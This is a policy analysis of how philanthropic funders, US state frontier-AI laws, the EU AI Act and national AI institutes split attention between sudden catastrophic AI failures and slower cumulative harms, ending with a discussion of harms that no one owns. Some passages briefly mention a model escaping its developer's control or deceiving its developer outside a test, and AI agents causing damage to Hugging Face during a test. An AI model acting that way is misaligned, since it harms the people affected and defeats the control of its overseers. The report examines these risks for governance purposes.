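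The sample is small and Coefficient chose it to showcase its largest ambitions, so the percentages don't describe the whole portfolio. A fuller list would probably have a larger unclassified share, since Coefficient also pays for courses, events and career advice. Adding BlueDot's $25.6 million grant from 2025 to the sample would raise the unclassified share to 28%.

Classifying only the grants in Coefficient's public database would introduce a different bias, because it would miss at least $240 million of alignment and control research. Manifund points out that the database omits the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute. In mid-October, it showed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two relevant funds, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone.

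Coefficient's biosecurity money goes in another cell, because much biosecurity work consists of societal safeguards against decisive failures. This funding grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Biosecurity appears to receive about one dollar in eight of the combined money from the AI and biosecurity programmes. As with most societal safeguards, it is debatable how much of this money should count as AI safety.

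Coefficient limits a call for proposals on AI governance to work on potential catastrophic risks, though it acknowledges that many projects could improve the results of society's wider adoption of AI. The grants directory Granted AI reproduces the call.

Coefficient set a similar limit for Project Tailwind, which it launched on 9 September 2026 to find founders for new AI safety organisations. Funding ranges from $200,000 to develop an idea to more than $200 million to expand a proven organisation. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The blog post *Open Thread 451* describes Coefficient's list of wanted projects as technical AI safety "or the surrounding infrastructure".

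That infrastructure could include much more than research on models. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have crash investigators, disease surveillance and deposit insurance. It points to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Disease surveillance and deposit insurance are societal safeguards, so a founder building their equivalents for AI would have a case for funding, provided the project addressed a catastrophic risk.

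However, gradual disempowerment could end in catastrophe without any single decisive event, so a project to prevent it might pass the filter, whereas a project to help victims of AI-assisted fraud probably would not. Coefficient's boundary therefore excludes cumulative harm that stays moderate in scale, but may include cumulative harm that could become irreversible.

Coefficient also has money for AI's broader effects, outside its AI safety fund. It invited projects to improve health and economic outcomes in a world that AI may transform, with total funding of $10–30 million (fundsforNGOs, *RFPs*, 2026). *Request for Proposals* (Budiman, 2026) lists that call under Coefficient's global health and wellbeing fund. The call is worth 1–3% of the $1 billion for AI safety, and some of the money may go to spreading AI's benefits rather than safeguarding against harm.

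### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has announced a broader programme. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote early in 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* listed young people, biosecurity and the safety of AI models under resilience, and by June the foundation had added cybersecurity.

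Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme. He writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle", and says society will also need independent research, public infrastructure and cooperation across industries.

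He supports this with the history of fire and electricity, where no single measure was enough. Cities burned before people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders before insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing made it safe enough for a child to flip a switch. Zaremba adds that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but that AI allows much less time.

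The analogy works well for cumulative harm, because a society can learn from many accidents it survives. It is less reassuring about decisive failures, since a society may not get the chance to improve its safeguards after the first one. Zaremba's own plan partly allows for this by including prevention and early detection of engineered pandemics, and work to keep humans in control of AI models.

The foundation's four resilience areas and its separate jobs programme cover both kinds of harm and both kinds of safeguard:

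| Area | Planned work | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-resilience | Detecting outbreaks, cleaning indoor air, protective equipment and medical countermeasures | Societal, decisive failure |
| Cyber-resilience | Defending important organisations that can't afford strong security | Societal, both harms |
| AI model safety | Independent testing, standards and alignment research | Model-level, mainly decisive failure |
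| Young people | Research on learning, development and human connection, to guide product design, schools and families | Both kinds of safeguard, cumulative harm |
| Jobs and Economic Futures | Research and practical responses to AI's effects on work and prosperity | Societal, cumulative harm |

Two of the five areas don't fit into a single cell. Cyber-resilience guards against both everyday fraud and large attacks. Research on young people might lead a company to change how its assistant talks to teenagers, or a school to change when pupils may use it.

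The list of priorities doesn't show how much money each will receive. Zaremba said in June that the foundation was working to finalise more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon. According to Manifund, it had not published a list of those grants by 1 November. Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is an estimate based on the June announcement and the foundation's wider plans. Equal shares would give each resilience area about $62 million, but bio-resilience could just as well receive most of the money. The foundation has named Dan Wattendorf as head of bio-resilience, which suggests early progress there but is weak evidence of how the money will be divided.

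The foundation has been more open about its community grants. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published on 1 October, lists 163 American nonprofits that would share $50 million. The recipients provide services such as legal aid, run arts organisations or report local news, and they may use the money to explore how AI could help them. The grants' stated purpose is to support community organisations and their use of AI, though some may also reduce cumulative harm, because stronger local newspapers could make a community harder to mislead. Manifund doesn't include these grants in its AI safety total. The foundation had already launched a similar $50 million fund in 2025, which explains how Manifund could put the foundation's AI safety giving that year at zero.

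### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF organises grants on behalf of wealthy donors. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was its only funder in 2025, and Moskovitz joined him for the main round of 2026. Shapira, who advised the fund in 2026, says in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that Tallinn's first priority is the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The measures Tallinn favours include speed limits on training, off-switches, and labels that tell people when they are talking to a machine. Off-switches mainly guard against decisive failures, and labels against everyday deception.

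The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its 2026 main round into three tracks, each with its own panel of recommenders, who assess applications and recommend grants. The Main Track had six recommenders, and the other two tracks had three each.

| Source of recommendations | Aim | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | Humanity's survival and flourishing in general | $10–20m | $13.49m |
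| Freedom Track | Avoiding concentrations of authority; using AI to strengthen freedom | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | Using AI to empower the disempowered | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | Adds recommendations alongside the three tracks | None | $10.40m |

The Freedom Track covers free speech, privacy, private property and the sovereignty of self-governing territories. The Fairness Track covers monopolies in AI development and the inclusion of more people in decisions about AI. Both sound closer to limiting cumulative harm than most AI safety funding does. The two tracks account for 62% of the round's money, so a reader might conclude that SFF now spends most of its money on limiting cumulative harm.

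But a track's total includes everything its recommenders supported, whatever the purpose. Recommenders in all three tracks evaluate every eligible application, so a Freedom recommender can support research on alignment. Even a grant that does concern freedom could address either decisive failures or cumulative harm, since a small group could use AI to seize power in a week or to accumulate it over twenty years.

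The Freedom Track received much more than SFF had expected, and Manifund doesn't give a reason. Part of the reason must be that the whole round grew from an estimated $14–28 million to $63.13 million, after Moskovitz added $29.03 million to Tallinn's $34.10 million. All of Moskovitz's money may have followed the Freedom recommenders. If it did, their track received $2.19 million from Tallinn, which is within SFF's original estimate for the track. That could be a coincidence, because Manifund's figures don't show how much each donor gave through each track. It would fit a donor's decision to back one panel's judgement better than a sudden change in the kinds of project that applied.

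A breakdown by organisation is more useful than one by track. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each of the 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding in 2025 to one or two causes, based on its website. It found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The AI category doesn't distinguish organisations working on alignment from those working on AI and democracy. Doing so would require sorting the AI grants again by harm and kind of safeguard.

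### Funders that start from cumulative harm

The largest omission from the AI safety totals is probably Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it pledged $500 million over five years. Its five areas are democracy, education, culture, labour and the economy, and security. The first four mainly concern cumulative harm, while security could include decisive failures. The coalition doesn't appear in Manifund's bulletin, even in the list of omitted funders.

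The pledge averages $100 million a year. To see how much difference it makes, suppose the OpenAI Foundation divides its $250 million equally among its four resilience areas, so $62.5 million goes to research on young people. Suppose also that all the other money in Manifund's table goes to preventing decisive failures, and all of Humanity AI's money goes to limiting cumulative harm.

| Money included for 2026 | Cumulative harm | Total | Share |
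|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's table | $62.5m | $1,852m | 3.4% |
| Plus Humanity AI's yearly average | $162.5m | $1,952m | 8.3% |
| Plus Coefficient's call on health and economic outcomes, at its maximum | $192.5m | $1,982m | 9.7% |

Counting Humanity AI's pledge more than doubles the apparent share of money for limiting cumulative harm, but the share remains small. The assumptions are crude and could make the share look too high or too low. Some money in Manifund's table goes to neither harm in particular, and some of Humanity AI's pledge may replace grants that its members would have made anyway. A fair count should also include Coefficient's biosecurity grants, if they aren't already in Manifund's figure, and a fifth of chipmaker NVIDIA's pledge of $250 million in computing power for safety research in Britain. Adding both to the money for preventing decisive failures would bring the share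 for cumulative harm back down to about 9%.

Humanity AI would have made up a much larger share of funding a year earlier. An extra $100 million for cumulative harm would have been 15% of the combined sum if added to Manifund's total for 2025, but it is only 5% if added to the total for 2026. Philanthropists can therefore give a larger share of their money to preventing decisive failures without cutting what they spend on jobs or democracy.

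The biggest unknown is the budget of the OpenAI Foundation's jobs programme, which neither Taylor nor Zaremba gives. The programme falls outside Manifund's $250 million. If it received a quarter of the foundation's planned $1 billion, the share of funding for limiting cumulative harm would rise from 9.7% to about 20%, a bigger change than the whole of Humanity AI makes.

Tests of economic safeguards can be expensive even when they involve few researchers. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes a $60 million study of unconditional cash by OpenResearch, a laboratory that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to start. For three years, about 1,000 people on lower incomes received $1,000 a month, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. These payments must have accounted for roughly $40 million of the cost. Recipients spent much of the money on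 essentials and had more freedom in decisions about work and housing, but the cash didn't solve problems such as chronic illness. The study tested a possible response to job losses but didn't examine losses caused by AI. Its first results came out in 2024, so its cost doesn't belong in the totals for 2025 or 2026.

A few AI safety funders also cover slower or structural harms. A German technology investor started the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with €50 million for three to seven years. The fund lists AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour alongside loss of control and biological weapons. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, which the large AI companies had published little about by mid-2024. These sums are small compared with Coefficient's.

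The division could also change because the donors' money comes from different sources. Manifund's founder suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Tallinn is a large shareholder in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Ford and MacArthur made their fortunes long before modern AI, although a broad stock market crash would hurt them too. A fall in the value of AI companies would therefore probably cut funding for preventing decisive failures more sharply than funding for limiting cumulative harm, while further growth would widen the gap.

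## How do governments and laws divide their attention?

Unlike philanthropists, governments can require safety work as well as pay for it. Three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and all three define catastrophe as the result of a single incident. The European Union has written duties that address both decisive failures and cumulative harm, but in 2026 it postponed most of the duties on cumulative harm.

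### What counts as a catastrophe in state law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act along the same lines, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for the rest of the country, so the three laws come close to a national standard.

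The laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and impose the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. They must also assess each new model for "catastrophic risk" and summarise the results, so the definition of that term determines what they have to look for.

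SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's archive of AI laws, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In either case, the harm must be one "arising from a single incident". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) likewise requires "a single incident involving a frontier model".

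The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
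|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1bn | More than $1bn | More than $1bn |
| Must come from a single incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

New York and Illinois have tightened California's procedures but still apply them to the same kind of harm. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company manages catastrophic risk as the law requires, but won't need to check how many users its model has misled.

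### One large incident and a thousand small ones

Suppose a model, acting without human supervision, breaks into a payroll company and destroys its records, causing $1.1 billion in damage. Because this is a cyberattack and the damage exceeds SB 53's $1 billion threshold, a large developer has to assess the risk of such an event and describe how it would reduce that risk.

Now suppose that the same model carries out a thousand unrelated break-ins at smaller firms over a year, each costing $2 million. The total is $2 billion, or 82% more than the payroll attack. But each break-in reaches only 0.2% of the threshold, so none counts as a catastrophe under SB 53.

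The answer could change if a court treated the break-ins as one incident. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" but not a "single incident". If all thousand break-ins had exploited the same flaw on the same night, a prosecutor could reasonably argue that they were a single incident. That argument would be much harder to make if they had used different methods against different victims over a year.

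An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made it easier to count many small harms together. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, shows that the bill then covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A thousand thefts organised by one gang could have counted as one scheme, but thefts by a thousand unconnected criminals would still have fallen outside the definition, so the draft covered only part of cumulative harm.

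It isn't clear why legislators dropped the extra words. The committee's September analysis of *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including narrower definitions, but does not mention this one. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation, though the legislature also broadened the law by lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50.

Another change may matter more for everyday crime. The July draft covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whereas the final law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who has a model write convincing emails, but picks the victims and approves each message himself, is overseeing the model, so his thefts would fall outside the definition even if they totaled $1 billion in a single day.

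California and New York also do not count falls in the value of shares as property damage. Without this exclusion, an embarrassing news story about a model might count as a catastrophe, because a rumour can change a company's market value by billions of dollars. But investors' losses on shares in a market crash would not count towards the $1 billion threshold either, even if an AI system had caused the crash.

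### Is the single-incident rule reasonable?

There is a good argument against simply adding up all the harm a product contributes to. A product with hundreds of millions of users will eventually contribute to more than 50 serious injuries, even if it is safer than what people used before. More than 50 people die on American roads on an ordinary day, but few people would call a particular model of car a catastrophic risk on that basis. If legislators counted harm this way, the catastrophic risk category would soon include every popular AI product, and regulators could no longer use it to identify the unusually dangerous ones.

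The rule also gives developers something they can test before release, which is much harder to do for cumulative harm.

These are reasons to keep cumulative harm out of the definition of catastrophe, but they aren't reasons against regulators counting it. All three states will publish yearly summaries of the critical safety incidents they review, with California's due from 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois' from 2029. A state could add estimates of total losses from smaller incidents to its summary without calling those losses catastrophic.

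Developers already have to report some smaller incidents. In all three states, it is a critical safety incident if a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured. It is also one if a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The same duty would not apply to a chatbot that strengthens a user's delusions, even if the user came to serious harm, because the chatbot has neither escaped control nor deceived its developer.

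California's law is also less likely to change on this point. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. The agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend any change to their laws, so they could propose a test for repeated harm if incident reports justified one.

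None of this makes smaller harms legal. Fraud and theft are still crimes, and the duties in New York's act add to those in other laws. States have also written laws for particular uses of AI. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) wrote that some states were considering bills on frontier models while others concentrated on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California has passed laws of both kinds. Its SB 243, also from 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

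SB 243 even lets injured users sue the company, while the RAISE Act does not. New York leaves enforcement of the RAISE Act to its attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Someone who read only the frontier laws would therefore underestimate how much attention states give to cumulative harm. But laws about particular uses cover only the harms legislators have already noticed, and they don't require anyone to add up losses across different uses.

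### Europe's two tracks

The European Union put both kinds of duty into one law, the AI Act of 2024. One set applies to *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, the most capable of the models that can do many different tasks. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

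The Act's definition of *systemic risk* is broader than the American definition of catastrophic risk. It covers effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. In principle, a slow decline in the quality of public debate could qualify.

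In practice the emphasis is narrower. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply, names four risks that they must always assess. OpenAI lists the same four in its Frontier Governance Framework: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code also tells developers to look for other systemic risks, such as damage to public mental health, democratic processes and economic security, but companies have more freedom to decide that one of these isn't serious enough to pursue.

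The other set of duties applies to *high-risk systems*, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must use suitable data, keep records and allow a person to oversee the results. One unfair rejection does limited damage, but if thousands of employers use the same software, the same mistake can keep a whole group of people out of work.

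The two sets of duties only roughly match the two kinds of harm. Harmful manipulation can build up slowly, while a high-risk system that helps run a power grid could fail all at once. Still, the rules on hiring, education and credit are the closest thing in European AI law to a general safeguard against cumulative harm.

### Enforcement for one and delay for the other

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on the same day, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force less than a week earlier, postponed them.

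| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the two new dates. Job applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection against unfair hiring software. The wait could be longer, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling its software in November 2027 could therefore keep an unchanged version outside the rules for years.

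The delay happened mainly because technical standards were not ready. The AI Act requires "suitable" data and "appropriate" accuracy, and the standards are supposed to define what those words mean in practice for companies. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission therefore proposed starting the duties once the standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates.

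A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that legislators chose fixed dates instead. They adopted the latest start dates the Commission had proposed, so the duties can't start earlier, even if the standards are ready early. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that fixed dates also disadvantage companies, because the deadlines will now apply even if the standards are unfinished. If the standards are late again, the same argument for postponement will apply.

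More than a hundred civil society organisations and trade unions opposed the wider package of changes when the Commission proposed it in November 2025, calling it a rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but worried about the delay, and they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency.

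That would have been a better compromise. A company can tell people that software is assessing them, and keep a record of the results, without a finished technical standard. The EU had also phased in its rules for general-purpose models, whose developers had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. Legislators could have given makers of hiring software a similar year to adapt.

The Omnibus weakened some protections against cumulative harm but added others. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the Omnibus's main changes a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and new prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. National Law Review therefore warns against treating the Omnibus as a general pause.

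Orrick also reports that the Omnibus gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The EU therefore strengthened oversight of the most capable models in the same summer that it postponed the rules for hiring software. The lack of standards is enough to explain the delay, so it need not reflect a deliberate preference for preventing decisive failures. But people affected by hiring software still have to wait for those rules to apply, while developers of the largest models already face possible fines.

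### The British and American institutes

Governments also employ people to study AI risks. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States founded an institute with the same name soon afterwards. Both institutes have since removed the word "safety" from their names.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement created a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute therefore dropped some kinds of cumulative harm and took on others that fit more easily under security.

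Its research agenda, published in May 2025, is similarly mixed. It covers cyber misuse, dangerous chemistry and biology, and AI systems that act on their own, all of which could lead to a decisive failure. It also covers criminal misuse, AI's influence on people and the resilience of society. The institute has surveyed the British public about emotional reliance on AI, for example, and reported in December 2025 that about a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year.

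The institute's grants give a rough idea of the balance:

| Programme | Published size | What it pays for | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | £8.5m announced in May 2024, with £4m in the first round | Research on protecting society from AI-related harms such as deepfakes and failures in finance or healthcare | Societal, both harms |
| Alignment Project | £15m at its launch in July 2025, £27m by February 2026 | Research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended | Model-level, mainly decisive failure |

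The Alignment Project is about three times as large. But some of its money comes from companies and charities, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, so the difference partly reflects what outside donors want to fund. The table also leaves out the institute's own research, which accounts for most of its spending. The institute has reported a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100, but has not published a breakdown by type of harm.

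The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess AI systems from rival countries. The department also made CAISI the main contact for companies that want the government to test their models. All three risks could lead to a decisive failure, and CAISI has no counterpart to the British grants for systemic safety.

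CAISI sometimes studies slower harms when they involve a foreign competitor. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek measured how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government. A steady supply of slanted answers from an American model could distort public debate in much the same way, but CAISI's instructions give it less reason to test American models for this.

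The American institute also has a much smaller budget. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, when it still had its old name. The British budget is roughly eight times as large at recent exchange rates, although the figures come from different years and CAISI can draw on other staff at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The small budget makes a narrow focus easier to defend, because $10 million would not pay for much additional work on employment, education and the news media, which other federal agencies know more about.

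### The official case for resilience

The International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends layers of protection, on the grounds that developers' safeguards will sometimes fail. One layer is preparing society to absorb the harm that gets through, which gives governments a reason to look beyond the models themselves. The report's examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats.

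This treats resilience as a backup for model-level safeguards. That makes sense for a cyberattack, which a better-trained model might have refused to carry out. It makes less sense for gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every model-level safeguard worked. A government that treats societal safeguards only as a backup may start building them too late.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from RAND, an American research organisation, goes further and treats resilience as a source of national strength. It starts from the idea that governments see AI as a set of races to develop AI that matches people across most tasks, use AI in the military and throughout the economy, dominate the world market, and avoid a large disaster. Jackson argues that reaching a new level of AI first only starts a longer contest, won by whoever keeps the most benefit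 after accounting for the accidents, misuse and disruption that AI causes.

Jackson expects such incidents to be common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to correct a mistake. AI agents are now entering many systems of this kind, and they act faster than the people who supervise them. Jackson also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies said they had a mature approach to governing autonomous agents.

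Most of the incidents he has in mind would cost between a few million and a few billion dollars, far less than a national catastrophe, but he points out that enough of them could add up to a very large loss. Many would therefore resemble the thousand break-ins that SB 53's definition leaves out.

An example with invented numbers shows how his argument works. Country A starts using a powerful new kind of AI and gains $100 billion a year from it, but loses $40 billion a year to incidents, leaving $60 billion. Country B starts two years later with the same gains but better defences, so it loses only $20 billion a year and keeps $80 billion. Eight years after A started, both countries have accumulated $480 billion, and from then on B is ahead.

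Jackson claims that even a modest advantage in resilience could overtake an early leader, but that depends heavily on the size of the advantage and the length of the head start. If B loses $35 billion a year instead of $20 billion, it needs 26 years to catch up. That would give A plenty of time to copy B's defences, or to use its early gains to extend its lead in other ways. The argument is much stronger if incidents are frequent and expensive, and Jackson says that resilience matters more as risks become more severe and spread more easily.

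The paper offers scenarios rather than forecasts, and Jackson deliberately leaves out how costs and benefits fall on different people. This omission matters for cumulative harm because a country could benefit overall by his accounting even if most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies and most of the losses fell on people who had lost their jobs or savings. A government that followed his reasoning alone would give protecting its power grid priority over protecting its call-centre workers, unless their unemployment threatened to disrupt the economy.

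He also argues that a lasting strategy depends less on how companies develop models than on how people deploy them. This is right about many everyday incidents. A hospital, for example, can decide where to use an AI agent and what to do when it fails. The argument is less convincing after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents did damage during a test, before any customer had deployed them. Hugging Face's defences could limit the harm, but only OpenAI could have confined the agents.

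Even so, Jackson gives governments a reason to fund societal safeguards regardless of how worried they are about catastrophe. An administration that mainly wants to win a race against China may have little interest in a safety report, but it has more reason to listen if frequent cyberattacks and failed AI projects are using up the economic gains it was counting on.

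## Which harms does no one own?

A government that wants to reduce the everyday losses Jackson describes has to work out whose job it is to prevent them, and some harms are nobody's job. A harm is an *ownership gap* when no single organisation combines the duty, authority and resources needed to prevent it. A consumer protection agency may have a duty to fight fraud but too few investigators. An AI company may have the money and the technical control to change its model, but no legal duty to do so.

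### Sorting harms by who is accountable

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sorted every society-wide harm from AI into one of six types by asking who is accountable for the technology. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who draw trees of yes-or-no questions to make sure they have covered every way a machine could fail. The first question in Critch and Russell's tree is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, created the AI. If so, the next questions are whether the creators expected a major effect on society, expected a substantial risk, meant to harm anyone, and were acting for a state.

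| Type | Position of the creators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is accountable | Trading programs from many firms cause a market crash |
| Bigger than expected | They expected no major effect | An advice chatbot spreads widely and leads groups of friends to quit their jobs |
| Worse than expected | They expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant makes its users distrust each other |
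| Willful indifference | They expected harm as a side effect | A company ignores staff who warn that its profitable product hurts users |
| Criminal weaponization | They intended harm and were not a state | Terrorists build AI for an attack |
| State weaponization | They intended harm on behalf of a state | A government uses AI in a war |

Diffusion of responsibility is the only harm in the table that lacks an accountable creator by definition, but others can also go unowned. In the chatbot story, people can download the software and run it offline, so its makers cannot withdraw it once the harm becomes clear. In the story about willful indifference, an outside auditor cannot understand the company's product-testing system, and no law requires the company to make it understandable. The auditor finds no fault, and the company carries on. Knowing who is to blame for a technology is therefore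 not always enough to know who can prevent its harm.

### How the gaps arise

Ownership gaps arise in at least four ways, and a single harm can involve several of them.

**Each contribution is too small to notice.** Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. One meal contains too little to notice, but the lead from many meals can damage a person's mental health over time. Each supplier could truthfully say that its own product had made nobody ill, so someone has to consider the total. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration does this. Critch and Russell pointed out in 2023 that the country had no comparable regulator for algorithms. Under the state laws on frontier models passed since then, only a single incident can count as a catastrophe.

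**Several companies' systems interact.** In May 2010, trading programs from many firms reacted to one another and cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell describe this "flash crash" as a harm for which nobody in particular was primarily responsible. That slightly overstates the case, because a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, which prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. But his orders could do so much damage only because other firms' programs reacted as they did, and no firm was accountable for how all the programs behaved together.

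**Most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the safeguard.** Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $20 million a year and prevents $100 million of fraud, mostly against people who are not its customers. If the safeguard brings in only $5 million of extra business, the company loses $15 million by adopting it, although society gains $80 million.

Experts see a similar mismatch across most AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three anonymous rounds, which let them read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. On a five-point scale, they typically rated users and the wider public 4 or 5 for vulnerability but no higher than 3 for responsibility. They gave governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose models 4 or 5 for responsibility, and usually gave the developers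 3 or 4 for vulnerability.

Such a mismatch between who is in danger and who is responsible is normal in aviation, where manufacturers and regulators are responsible for passengers' safety. Mandatory standards and liability give manufacturers a reason to protect passengers. Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalents for AI new or missing. Their survey shows who experts think should act, which may differ from who has a legal duty to.

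**Nobody measures the total harm.** The email assistant in Critch and Russell's story learns that people accept its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous about offending someone. Over several years, much of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. The company tracks how often people use the suggestions but never asks how they feel about their email, so its data don't show the problem.

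Even official statistics on a harm may not show how much AI contributed to it. American consumers reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that figure doesn't show how much of the fraud depended on AI. A regulator could therefore watch losses rise without knowing whether to put pressure on AI developers, banks or telephone companies.

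Kasirzadeh calls a broader version of this gap "the risk fragmentation problem". Specialists in social, catastrophic and existential risks use different terms and methods, and their assessments rarely connect. A bank regulator might record more deepfake fraud while an election official records less trust in the news, and neither would notice that the same tools were causing both. Kasirzadeh bases her argument on how risk frameworks are organised. This gives good grounds for looking for blind spots, but she doesn't document a real harm that went unnoticed because of them or measure how much damage they have done.

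### Which risks do official documents cover least?

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in 684 American federal documents about AI, dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. They used scores that an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given each document for its coverage of 24 risks. Brief mentions of a risk scored lower than descriptions of concrete measures against it, which usually ran to a paragraph or more.

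| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that describe concrete measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 (22%) |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 (39%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 (43%) |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 (29%) |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 (26%) |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 (19%) |
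| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 | 1 (5%) |
| Loss of value of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 (11%) |

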